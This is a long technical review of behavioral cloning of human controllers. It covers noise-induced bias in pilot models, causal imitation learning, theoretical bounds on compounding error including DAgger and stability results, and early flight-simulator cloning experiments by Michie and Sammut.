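estimated response = G − e^(−τ/τn) · e^(−jωτ) · (G + 1/H)

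If the noise fades in much less time than the delay, the second term vanishes and the fit gives G. If the noise lasts much longer than the delay, and the delay is short compared with the movements of interest, G cancels and the fit gives −1/H. In Wingrove's main simulation, the delay τ and the noise's fading time τn were both 0.2 seconds, so the factor e^(−τ/τn) is 0.37. Noise that fades in 0.05 seconds would reduce it to 0.02, and noise that lasts 0.5 seconds would raise it to 0.67. As this factor predicts, the simulations showed more bias with longer-lasting noise and less with longer delays.

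Recent measurements suggest where people fall on this scale. Ortiz Moya, Pool and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Varying Human Operator Identification with Box-Jenkins Models*, fitted models to 15 runs by three people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. They estimated a delay of 0.25 to 0.31 seconds and a noise time constant of 0.05 to 0.17 seconds. Putting each run's values into the formula gives factors from less than 0.01 to 0.23, with a median of about 0.09. If these estimates are typical, shifting the record removes most of the bias when people track a target on a screen. However, three people are a small sample, and noise from fatigue or wandering attention could last much longer.

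The delay protects the fit only if the program cannot use the most recent error. An ordinary clone that maps the latest camera image to the current action has no such restriction. Searching for the best-fitting shift doesn't reliably help either. When Wingrove tried different shifts on the human data, the parameter model fitted best at 0.2 seconds, a plausible human delay, but the two flexible methods fitted best with no shift, because that let them exploit the noise.

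Careless logging can cause worse errors. Suppose the human's noise in the one-number example is white, which normally causes no bias, and there is no disturbance. If the log pairs each action with the state one step later, after the action has taken effect, the fitted rule is u = +0.5x. Its magnitude is correct, but its sign is wrong because a push to the right is followed by a position further right. A clone following this rule would increase every deviation by 50% per step.

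### When a fit is too good

A model with enough freedom can fit everything the pilot did, including the noise. Taylor and Balakrishnan (1967) pointed this out for the frequency methods of the time in *Identification of Human Response Models in Manual Control Systems*. If the input is random and the analyst divides the pilot's output by the error at every frequency, the resulting model reproduces the output exactly, leaving a remnant of zero. Analysts avoided this by smoothing the estimates across frequencies, which undercut the claim that the frequency method let the model take any form.

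Taylor and Balakrishnan preferred to limit the model's memory by assuming that the pilot's output depends only on about the last second of the error, since the estimated influence of older errors was close to zero. Linear models of this kind typically accounted for 65 to 90% of the power in a pilot's output over a four-minute run. The figure was somewhat higher for shorter runs, as one would expect if the models were partly fitting noise.

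Researchers can measure how much of a pilot's output is predictable by having the pilot repeat a run with the same input. The part of the output that the input determines stays the same each time, while random variation shrinks when the runs are averaged. In one example, 91.7% of the output was linear, 4.5% was random, and at most 3.8% was left for nonlinear or changing behavior. A deterministic clone that accounted for more than about 95% of that pilot's output would have been fitting noise. Few sets of demonstrations allow this check, because it needs repeated runs under identical conditions.

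Taylor and Balakrishnan seem to disagree with Wingrove about the standard remedy for the bias, which is to correlate the pilot's input and output with the known disturbance. Wingrove wrote that this eliminates the bias, while they cited a proof that it has no effect. They are right for one run at one frequency, because the known signal multiplies both the input and the output and cancels when one is divided by the other. The benefit comes from averaging over long records, or from concentrating the disturbance in a few sine waves so that it stands out from the noise at those frequencies.

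Fitting a flexible model can also indicate a strategy that the controller didn't use. In *Constraints in Identification of Multi-Loop Feedforward Human Control Models*, Drop, Pool and colleagues (2016) simulated a controller that tracked a predictable target while ten sine waves disturbed the vehicle. One version responded only to the error, while the other also used feedforward, meaning it acted on the target's movement, as pilots do in pursuit control. For each version, they generated 50 sets of random noise and fitted a large family of linear models to the records.

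The selected models reproduced about 98% of the control signal's variance. Yet many of the models fitted to the error-only controller included a feedforward response that the controller did not have. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which are widely used to penalize extra parameters, did not prevent this. The false response had nearly the same shape as real feedforward and about a fifth of its strength. But it was half a cycle out of phase, so a copy that used it would push against the target's movement. An analyst could spot the reversal only if they already knew what the true response looked like.

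A heavier penalty on parameters caused the opposite mistake. When the controller did use feedforward, some models of it had no feedforward path and instead reproduced its effect by accumulating the error over time. They fitted almost as well. This matters for a clone because the two structures would behave differently with a new target.

The models recovered the response to the error much better. In the error-only case, they recovered it very well except at high frequencies, where some of them fitted the noise. The strong disturbance probably helped. The direct method, which ignores the feedback problem, was more accurate than a two-stage method below about 7 radians per second, the range that matters most for control. Drop and colleagues had expected the two-stage method to do better because it uses the known target and disturbance to build a noise-free version of the error before fitting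 the controller. In a follow-up, *Objective Model Selection for Identifying the Human Feedforward Response in Manual Control* (2018), Drop, Pool and colleagues eliminated the false feedforward with an extra penalty on complexity. They set the size of the penalty by simulating a controller like the one they expected to find, and left tests on human data for later.

### What the model assumes about the noise

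*Adaptive Control* explains that under feedback, an incorrect noise model can bias the estimate of the system even when its equations have the right structure.

Ortiz Moya and colleagues encountered this while trying to follow pilots whose strategies change during a run. The usual tool, the ARX model, predicts the next control movement from earlier movements and errors. It is fast and simple, but it gives the noise the same internal dynamics as the pilot's response to the error, as though both passed through the same muscles. The alternative, a Box-Jenkins model, gives the noise its own dynamics.

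In simulations with constant behavior, the Box-Jenkins model was nearly unbiased whatever the type or amount of noise. The ARX model was far off for the simplest type of noise and did much better for other types, though two of its coefficients were still wrong by around 50% in most cases.

The results were less clear when the plant suddenly changed from roughly an integrator to roughly a double integrator and the estimates had to track the change. The Box-Jenkins model took about five times as long to settle as the ARX model and was often unstable. The ARX model's remaining error was mostly in the parameters that describe the muscles. The ARX model also usually tracked the gain and the response to the error's rate of change slightly better than the Box-Jenkins model did. Those two quantities make up most of the stabilizing strategy, so a biased model may still capture what a copy needs most.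 Both models detected the change of strategy in the three human subjects, but their estimates could not be checked because the true values were unknown.

### The same problem in imitation learning

Decades later, machine-learning researchers studied the problem as temporally correlated noise. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) give the example of a quadcopter pilot trying to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind keeps pushing the craft left, so in the recordings a craft on the left tends to be heading further left, and a clone may learn to steer that way. Swamy and colleagues suggest that such noise could explain why imitation-trained policies sometimes get stuck repeating an action, although other researchers attribute this to causal confusion, which a later section covers.

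In the quadcopter example, the recorded action is the heading the quadcopter took, which includes the effect of the wind, so gusts can spoil the demonstrations. If the log recorded the position of the pilot's stick instead, the wind would be an outside disturbance, like d in the table above, and would improve the estimate. This could make otherwise inadequate demonstrations usable.

As a remedy, Swamy and colleagues propose instrumental variables, a method from econometrics that dates back to a 1928 book on tariffs on animal and vegetable oils. An instrumental variable influences the state but is unrelated to the current noise. In the linear case, dividing the average product of the instrument and the action by the average product of the instrument and the state recovers the operator's rule, because the noise averages out of the first product.

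They use an earlier state as the instrument. In their basic model, each action contains fresh noise plus the noise from the step before, so n(t) = e(t) + e(t−1). In the one-number example without a disturbance, this noise lowers the ordinary fitted gain from 0.5 to 0.25. Using x(t−1) as the instrument gives an estimate of exactly 0.5, because that state came before both parts of the current noise.

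DoubIL and ResiduIL are algorithms for training nonlinear policies. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone and runs it in a simulator for one step from each recorded state. It then trains a new policy to predict the expert's next recorded action from the simulated next state. The simulated state doesn't contain the noise that affected the recorded action, so the new policy can't learn to rely on it. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy against a second network that learns to predict the policy's errors from the previous state. If the second network can predict them, the policy's rule is still wrong.

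Swamy and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots. The experts were trained programs, and the noise was artificial. Both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions more closely than behavior cloning did, and with enough data they nearly equaled the expert's performance on the walking robots. If the resulting policy differs greatly from an ordinary clone despite plenty of data, correlated noise is probably present, and it is strongest in the states where the two policies differ most.

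The method requires noise that is correlated over only a limited time. If the correlation lasts longer, the instrument has to be an older state, which reveals less about the current one, and the guarantee on the policy's performance weakens. In the one-number example, noise with a correlation of 0.8 never disappears completely. Without a disturbance, using x(t−1) as the instrument raises the fitted gain only from 0.07 to 0.13. Using older states never raises it above 0.2, the gain of pilot B, whose recordings are identical. With a disturbance of ten times the noise variance, the instrument makes the estimate slightly worse, lowering it from 0.42 to 0.39.

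Recording the disturbance d avoids this difficulty, because d(t−1) is then a valid instrument however long the noise lasts, and the estimate is exactly 0.5. Pilot researchers in the 1960s applied the same idea one frequency at a time by correlating with a known sum of sine waves. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a similar result for learning an unknown plant under a known controller. Fitting the loop's response to an independent outside signal recovers the correct answer for linear systems whatever the noise's spectrum, but leaves a small bias for nonlinear ones. Someone building a clone would have the same advantage if the log included the disturbances that some researchers add while recording, as described in the first section.

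Later work relaxes the assumptions about the noise. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) allows the noise to affect action sequences of any length and develops a theory for identifying valid instruments. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish noise that nobody can see from information the expert has and the clone lacks. Their algorithm uses the history of each run as the instrument and outperformed earlier methods of this type on simulated control tasks, including some with robots.

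Information that only the expert has can push the fitted gain in the other direction. Suppose a pilot with no noise corrects the displayed deviation with a gain of 0.5, and also feels persistent gusts through the seat and directly cancels half of each one. If the gusts have a step-to-step correlation of 0.8, a clone trained only on the display gets a gain of 0.93, because the fit treats both corrections as responses to the deviation. That gain still stabilizes the one-number plant, but it is almost twice the pilot's, and the same proportional increase would destabilize the previous section's loop, where the pilot has a 0.25-second delay.

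## Theorems on how a copy's errors accumulate

Even if the recordings are free of the biases described in the previous section and the clone predicts the human's actions well, it will still make occasional mistakes, and each mistake changes the states it meets next. Since 2010, researchers have proved a series of theorems about how much these mistakes can worsen performance over a long run. The early theorems treat an action as a choice from a list, such as steering left or right. Later ones treat it as a quantity, such as the angle of a stick, and reach more pessimistic conclusions.

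### Mistakes the clone cannot undo

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the bound that most later work starts from. It applies to a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the clone's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of ε per step on the states the expert visits, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

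As long as the clone has agreed with the expert at every step, it is in a state the expert would have reached, so its chance of disagreeing next is the one measured on the demonstrations. Adding these chances over T steps shows that the clone leaves the expert's path with probability at most εT. Once it has left, ε gives no information about its behavior, and it may incur the maximum cost at every remaining step, which adds at most T. The expected added cost is therefore at most εT times T, or εT².

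With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. The total cost over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing for a clone that is right 99% of the time. If the clone could undo every mistake at the next step, its expected cost would be εT, or 1.

Some tasks really are this unforgiving. Imagine a car on a narrow causeway. The expert always drives straight, while the clone has a 1% chance per step of swerving into the water, where every remaining step costs 1. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the sum for a case like this. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1. For ε = 0.01, the totals are:

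| Steps (T) | Cost if the clone recovers at once | Cost on the causeway | εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

In the causeway example, the cost of a short run is about half of εT², so it grows with the square of the run's length, as the bound does. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by 70. Beyond 100 steps, the growth slows only because the car is nearly always in the water already.

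A mistake can have lasting effects without anything as final as drowning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training the program receives the correct previous item, but at test time it has to use its own last answer. Kääriäinen's formula for the number of mistakes fits a sequence with two symbols, where an error flips the answer and later answers stay wrong until another error flips them back. With a 1% error rate in training, about 29 of 100 answers are wrong at test time. (Software agents that write one token at a time also work from their own output, as a later section discusses.)

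*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) suggests that T can be read as an effective horizon, which is how long a single mistake can keep having consequences, instead of the length of the whole task. The pilot in the earlier delay example reduced a swing to 22% of its size in 1.2 seconds. A clone that inherited this ability would have an effective horizon of a few seconds even on a flight of several hours, but without it the clone could carry one error for the rest of the flight.

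### Asking the expert about the clone's own states

The bound has to assume the worst after the first mistake because the demonstrations don't show what the expert would do next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed collecting that information with a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first clone on the recording.
2. The clone performs the task while a computer logs every state that comes up. In some versions the expert takes over for a random fraction of the steps.
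3. For each logged state, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The program records this action, but the plant never receives it.
4. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier data and trains a new clone on the whole set.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program keeps the clone that performs best in validation.

If a clone drifts toward the edge of the road, the next clone's training data will show the expert steering back, which a good driver's ordinary demonstrations might never include.

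This changes the bound because ε now measures the clone's mistakes in states that the clone itself reaches. If the expert takes over immediately after a wrong action, that action adds at most some amount u to the total cost. The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout, then gives the clone control of the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each extension changes the outcome only if the clone disagrees with the expert at the newly added step, which happens with average probability ε and adds at most u. After T extensions the clone controls the whole run, and the extra cost is at most uεT.

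In the example with ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 3 if the expert can repair any mistake at a cost of 3. On the causeway, even the expert can't get out of the water, so u can be as large as T and the bound is εT² again. Ross and colleagues point out that u stays small if the expert, after taking over, soon gets back to the states it normally visits. DAgger's advantage in the theorem therefore depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes and teach the copy to do the same.

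The guarantee also requires that the learner can fit the expert's data well. Each clone may face states missing from its training data, so early clones can do badly. But the states where a clone fails go into the next training set, and a suitable learning algorithm can't keep failing in the same places. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one clone's error on the states it visits is close to the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. If even that policy fits the data poorly, for example because the clone lacks a sensor the task requires, the guarantee is weak.

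Bagnell describes the effect in a racing game. An ordinary clone, which steered by a linear rule from the screen image, failed three or four times per lap. DAgger soon brought this close to zero with the same number of examples from the teacher. More demonstrations did not help the ordinary clone. Its error on held-out demonstrations was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting, and a linear rule was adequate for the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a similar advantage for DAgger when the expert can see more of the state than the learner. In its experiments, DAgger performed best on every task and learned faster than reinforcement learning.

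Step 3 is easy for a planning program but awkward for a human controller. A person watching the clone drive can turn a wheel, but the car doesn't respond. How strongly a person corrects may depend on seeing or feeling the previous correction take effect. The theorem assumes the answers are the expert's true actions, but a person's answers might differ from what they would do at the controls.

### How many demonstrations are enough

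Ross and Bagnell's theorem takes ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues instead ask how well any learner can do with N demonstrations of a task that has a finite number of states, S. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, a clone can copy that action wherever the demonstrations include it. The clone then errs only in states missing from the demonstrations, which on average account for at most about S/N of the expert's visits at each step. Substituting S/N for ε gives an extra cost of about ST²/N, ignoring constant factors. For an expert who chooses actions at random, the result grows by only a factor of log N.

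They then prove that no algorithm can beat ST²/N in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the learner can run the task itself N times and get the right action from the expert in every state it visits, so DAgger has no worst-case advantage over plain behavior cloning.

The causeway shows how this can happen. Suppose it has rare junctions where every road but one leads into the water. Once the learner is in the water, asking the expert is useless. The learner can discover the right road only by meeting that junction, which happens no more often when it drives than when the expert does. DAgger's better bound relied on the expert being able to repair the learner's mistakes, which it can't do here.

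Rajaraman and colleagues also noticed that behavior cloning needs only one demonstration to perfectly solve the example that Ross and Bagnell had used to show that costs can grow quadratically. The example assumes a clone with error rate ε, whether or not a sensible learner would ever produce one. Harder examples were needed to show that quadratic growth is a limit on learning.

If the learner knows enough about how the plant works to calculate where each action leads, an algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues call Mimic-MD reduces its shortfall relative to the expert to at most about ST^1.5/N, which is ten times less for T = 100. The algorithm copies the expert in familiar states and, in unfamiliar ones, chooses actions that make its later states resemble the expert's. It can therefore correct a mistake without having seen the expert do so.

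### A bound without a horizon penalty

In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved a more encouraging result. As Simchowitz and colleagues summarize it, a longer horizon may do no harm if the clone minimizes log-loss, the usual objective for models that choose from a list. Log-loss penalizes a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to each recorded action, and the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero.

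A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the expert follows one of M deterministic rules, and the learner knows the list. Minimizing log-loss then means choosing any rule that agrees with every recorded action. Let p be the fraction of complete runs in which a given rule would disagree with the expert at least once. That rule survives N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). With 95% probability, therefore, every surviving rule has

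p ≤ ln(20M)/N

A run in which the clone never disagrees with the expert costs the same as the expert's, and any other run costs at most T more. If p is the probability of a disagreement during a run, the expected extra cost is therefore at most pT. With 1,000 rules and 1,000 demonstrations, p is at most about 0.01, so the expected extra cost is at most about 1% of T, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000.

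Ross and Bagnell's bound gives the same answer here. If no run has more than one disagreement, ε is p/T, so εT² equals pT. As the task gets longer, Ross and Bagnell hold the error per step fixed, while the log-loss argument holds the number of demonstrations fixed. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, which lowers the error per step.

Rajaraman and colleagues allow the expert to use a different rule at every step, so a longer demonstration also has more rules to learn. With 1,000 possible rules for each of 100 steps, M is 1,000^100 and the limit on p rises from 0.01 to 0.69, which brings back the extra factor of T. A pilot who follows the same rule throughout a flight is closer to the favorable case, but a landing has distinct phases and falls somewhere in between.

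The argument also holds only if the expert's rule is on the list. Bagnell considers assumptions of this kind generally far too strict. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) gives a practical reason to doubt them: robots and people perceive and move differently, so a robot often can't reproduce what the person does. If a learner has to make some mistakes, it has to interact with the environment to find out which ones have serious consequences.

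### When errors have a size

None of these bounds applies directly to continuous controls such as a stick or a steering wheel. A clone that turns the wheel 1.99 degrees when the human would have turned it 2 has still chosen a different action. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for a continuous rule, n perfect samples can reduce the typical error to about 1/n while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. ε would then be 1, and the earlier theorems would guarantee nothing. Rounding actions to a fixed list doesn't solve this, because the rounding errors can compound too.

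The total deviation depends instead on the size of each error and on whether the loop shrinks or amplifies it. Suppose each action pushes the state off course by δ, and the loop multiplies the existing deviation by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.5, the deviation never exceeds 2δ, as in the first section's crosswind example. With a factor of 1, it reaches 100δ after 100 steps, and with a factor of 1.05, it reaches about 2,600δ. For a steering error of 0.01 degrees, these deviations are 0.02, 1 and 26 degrees.

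Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of the first case. If the clone and the plant form an exponentially stable loop, the total loss from the clone's errors is at most a fixed multiple of its total error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. For a loop that halves deviations and a clone with a gain of 0.5, the multiple is 5. Compounding error is therefore not a danger when the clone is known to have inherited the stabilizing strategy. A learner that knows the plant could ensure this by considering only policies that stabilize it, but a learner that has only recordings can't check whether a policy does.

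The paper's main theorem shows how badly a clone's errors can accumulate even in a setting that looks safe. The plant is exponentially stable both by itself, so deviations die out even if nobody acts, and under the expert's control. The plant and the expert are both smooth and deterministic. The theorem requires the clone to be "simple", meaning that it responds smoothly to the current state alone and that any randomness in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

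For some families of such problems, a learner can achieve very small error on the demonstrations, yet every algorithm that produces simple clones fails on at least one problem in the family. On that problem, the clone's error in operation is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling that depends on the clone's smoothness. An error of one millionth would grow to order 1 in under 300 steps. The theorem covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including methods that try to infer the expert's goals or already know the cost of each state.

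### Two plants with the same demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of plants that an observer of the experts can't tell apart. Each has two state variables, p and q, and two controls, u₁ and u₂. With the one free number in the construction set to 0.2, plant A is

p(t+1) = 1.2p(t) + 0.3q(t) + u₁(t)

q(t+1) = −0.3p(t) + 0.6q(t) + u₂(t)

and plant B is

p(t+1) = −0.95p(t) + 0.3q(t) + u₁(t)

q(t+1) = 0.6q(t) + u₂(t)

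Both are stable without any control. In plant B, p changes sign at each step and shrinks by 5%. In plant A, a deviation in p grows at first, but it pushes q in the opposite direction, and q then pulls p back. (Exponential stability allows a temporary rise of this kind as long as the effect eventually fades at a steady rate.)

Plant A's expert uses u₁ = −1.2p − 0.3q and u₂ = 0.3p. Plant B's expert uses u₁ = 0.95p − 0.3q and u₂ = 0. Each expert brings p to zero in one step and lets q shrink by 40% per step. If every demonstration starts with p = 0, then p stays at zero, both experts use u₁ = −0.3q and u₂ = 0, and the recordings are identical.

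A clone learns the response to q from these recordings, but not the response to p. Suppose it uses u₁ = ap − 0.3q for some number a. The −0.3q term cancels the effect of q on p in both plants, which leaves p(t+1) = (1.2 + a)p(t) in plant A and p(t+1) = (a − 0.95)p(t) in plant B. Plant A is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and plant B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilizes both.

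Imitation causes the damage in plant A by removing the plant's own means of recovery. Without a controller, q pulls p back. The expert cancels that influence and corrects p directly instead. The clone learns the cancellation but not the correction, because only the cancellation appears in the data.

The table shows how |p| changes after a push sets p to 1 while q is zero. The clone uses a = −0.125, the choice that limits the damage if the plant is the worse one.

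| Controller | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plant A | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| None, plant B | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Clone, either plant | 4.2 | 37 | 1,400 |
| The plant's own expert | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a purely linear example like this, the clone would be safe as long as p stayed at exactly zero. The full construction therefore adds a second region of the state space, where half the demonstrations begin. There, the expert follows a curved rule that no finite set of recordings fully determines, and its first action takes the state exactly to zero. The clone's first action is slightly off, which leaves the state near the origin with a small deviation in p. The demonstrations never covered that direction, and the deviation starts to grow.

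The clone could avoid the instability by not copying the response to q, but then it would no longer match the demonstrations. Keeping the plant stable is trivial here, since doing nothing achieves it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a simple clone can't be guaranteed to both keep the plant stable and imitate the expert.

They also simulated a plant of this type and measured the largest deviation in p, which the expert would have kept at zero. With an ordinary neural-network clone, this deviation grew during training even as the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better. But sending no control input, or purely random input, beat every learned policy. Both caused larger deviations at first, which the plant then damped.

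The score counted only the deviation in p. A controller that does nothing resembles the expert very little, and it would fail at once on a plant that needs active control, such as a pole balanced on a cart. The experiment still shows that a copy can be worse than no controller at all, even when the expert is stabilizing and the copy's prediction error is small.

### Ways around the result

Each restriction on the clone turns out to be necessary for the proof. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable plant, x(t+1) = ±1.1x(t) + u(t) (the number 1.1 is an example), where the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. Any smooth rule that depends only on x amplifies deviations under one of the two signs. A clone can escape in several ways:

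- It can alternate between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x. One of the two cancels x completely, so the deviation is gone within two steps.
- It can remember its last action and the result, work out the sign, and respond correctly from then on.
- It can choose between the two actions by flipping a coin. Each flip has a 50% chance of removing the deviation and otherwise multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps the chance that any deviation remains is about one in a thousand, but if it does remain, it is more than 2,600 times its original size.
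- It can let the sign of its response depend on the size of x, switching back and forth between ever narrower bands near zero. This is deterministic, but far from smooth.

The second resembles how pilots adjust to a changed aircraft. It also means a clone with memory could stabilize a plant that no memoryless clone can, provided it learned during training to use its memory that way.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker limit for a broader class of smooth but random policies, whose error in operation either grows exponentially or, as data accumulate, falls more slowly than their error on the demonstrations. They regard the success of complicated policies as preliminary evidence for current practice in robotics, where policies often commit to several actions at once. Zhang and colleagues have since proved guarantees for committing to several actions and for adding noise during recording,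 both discussed in a later section.

Better data can also remove the problem. If the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction at each step after the first, an ordinary smooth clone's error in operation grows in proportion to the horizon rather than exponentially. In the example, a single demonstration with p = 1 would be enough, because plant A's expert would respond with −1.2 and plant B's with 0.95. More generally, a smooth clone that is accurate throughout a region must also have approximately the right gains there. This guarantee doesn't require the plant to be stable by itself, so it also covers balancing tasks.

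Without such data, the worst case is a plant that is unstable by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then double at every step whatever policy the learner produces, including policies with memory, randomness or abrupt switches. The tricks above work with one unknown sign, but a plant with many state variables has too many possibilities to hedge against. The theorem requires the number of variables to grow with the logarithm of the horizon. A run of 100 steps needs at least 43, and even a run of two steps needs 12, so the theorem doesn't cover a pole on a cart, which is usually described by four.

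### What the theorems leave open about human data

A worst-case theorem shows that a bad plant exists for every learner, but not how often an aircraft or a crane behaves like one. The 5% growth rate per step comes from a plant designed to defeat imitation, and most of the bounds contain constants that nobody has measured for a real task.

The experts in Simchowitz and colleagues' theorems also differ from people in that they respond to the current state instantly, smoothly and without noise. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested part of this assumption on human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks. Their model predicted a person's action best from the camera image from ten steps earlier, and every delay shorter than 18 steps gave better predictions than the current image. This couldn't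 happen if people's actions depended only on the current state and the images showed that state fully.

In the same work, Lazzati and colleagues extend the theory to policies that act on old observations. They prove that the error can grow as 2^T when a policy uses only the current observation. When it uses observations k steps old, the error bound is of order (k+1)^(T/k). With k = 10, the bound grows by about 27% per step, compared with 100% for the policy without delay. Delay helps in these worst cases because the clone's own reactions cause the growth, so slower reactions do less harm. Delay is still dangerous on a plant that needs prompt correction, which is consistent with the laboratory finding that delay destabilizes a loop.

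Researchers can use DAgger to test directly for compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) uses a variant, HG-DAgger, to test whether executing many actions per observation helps mainly by limiting compounding error. If it does, the advantage should shrink once training includes states the clone itself caused.

Human noise can both help and hurt a copy. A pilot's remnant provides some of the spread that the favorable theorem requires. But that theorem also assumes that the recorded actions follow the expert's rule exactly, and persistent noise can bias the fitted gain. None of these theorems determines which effect is larger for a given pilot.

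Human noise doesn't necessarily vary the state in every direction, either. In Wingrove's formation-flying recordings, roll angle and sideways position never varied independently, so the data couldn't show how the pilot would respond if one changed without the other. This is the same kind of gap as the missing response to p, and a gust of wind could put a clone in a state the recordings don't cover.

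## Early simulator experiments that copied pilots' actions

Researchers cloned human controllers decades before anyone proved these theorems. Between 1969 and the mid-1990s, Donald Michie and his circle recorded people balancing poles and flying simulated aircraft, used a program to turn the recordings into rules, and then used the rules to perform the same tasks. The clones often performed more smoothly than the people they copied, but they could fail when conditions changed.

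### Balancing a pole

Chambers and Michie (1969), in *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task*, recorded a person keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their program, BOXES, divided the possible states into boxes and counted the person's left and right pushes in each one. When the program took over, it pushed in the direction the person had chosen more often in the current box.

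This averages out the person's slips better in boxes the person visited more often. Suppose the person picks the right push 90% of the time in a certain box. The chance that the wrong push has the higher tally is 10% after one visit, 2.8% after three and about 0.09% after nine. A clone that has learned a slip also repeats it every time it returns to the box, whereas the person would probably choose correctly on the next visit.

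Averaging is therefore weakest in the boxes that matter most for recovery, because a skilled person rarely lets the pole lean far and the boxes for large deviations get few visits or none. Averaging also doesn't correct a consistent mistake. If a person picks the wrong push in a box 60% of the time, a clone trained on enough visits to that box will pick it every time.

In 1990, Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie returned to pole balancing and reported the clean-up effect. In *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (1996), Sammut calls their study the first demonstration of behavioral cloning, although Michie traces the method's early success to the 1969 work.

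### Ninety recorded flights

In 1992, Claude Sammut, Michie and two colleagues applied the method to flying, which requires several controls at once. They modified a flight simulator so that it wrote to a log whenever the pilot changed a control. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, with a mouse as the control stick and keys for thrust and flaps. The route had seven stages:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
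2. Level out and continue to a point 32,000 feet from the start.
3. Turn right to a heading of about 330 degrees.
4. At a north–south distance of 42,000 feet, turn left toward the runway.
5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend while staying in line.
7. Land.

Each flight produced up to 1,000 log entries, for a total of about 90,000. Each entry held 20 values, including the aircraft's position, speed, angles and control settings.

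The log gained an entry only when a pilot changed a control, so it omitted the moments when the pilot left the controls alone. These moments can make up most of a flight. Rui Camacho later recorded turns in a simulated F-16 ten times a second, and *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones* (Camacho and Brazdil, 2001) reports that moments without a change outnumbered changes by 36 to 1.

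The researchers then had to decide which state each action was a response to. They paired each action with the state from a fixed time earlier, to allow for the pilot's reaction time, though Sammut admits that there is no way of knowing what the pilot was actually responding to. A single fixed delay can't be right for every action. Pilots take at least a second to respond to sudden events in flight, several times the delays in the tracking experiments, but they also prepare for events before they happen.

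A program called C4.5 turned the data into decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether the airspeed is above a certain value, and each series of results leads to an action. C4.5 could predict only categories, so the researchers divided each control's range into steps based on the settings each pilot used most often. The program treated these steps as unrelated labels, so it could not represent that a strong pull on the stick is closer to a gentle pull than to a push.

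For each pilot, the researchers built a separate tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages, or 28 trees in all. The controls were the elevators (which raise or lower the nose), the rollers (which bank the wings), the thrust and the flaps. The researchers never mixed data from different pilots, because people fly the same route in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators. In a review that Michie summarizes, Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko likewise found that the best clones in four fields always came from a single person's examples.

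Finally, the researchers pruned the trees, cutting away branches and testing the result in the simulator until a tree could no longer control the plane. They used the smallest tree that could still control it.

### A rule for take-off

One of the simplest trees sets the elevators during take-off. It has three branches:

- If elevation > 4, then level_pitch.
- If elevation ≤ 4 and airspeed ≤ 0, then level_pitch.
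- If elevation ≤ 4 and airspeed > 0, then pitch_up_5.

Elevation is the angle of the nose above the horizon in degrees, and pitch_up_5 is a strong pull on the stick. The rule keeps the stick centered while the aircraft stands still, then pulls it back once the aircraft is moving, until the nose rises past 4 degrees.

The nose usually rises past 4 degrees to about 11, close to the pilot's own value, because the autopilot applies each command late to match the pilot's reaction time. The stick sets how fast the nose rises, so the overshoot is roughly that speed times the delay. With half the total delay, the nose would stop near 7.5 degrees. The 4-degree figure therefore makes sense only with the delay the researchers chose.

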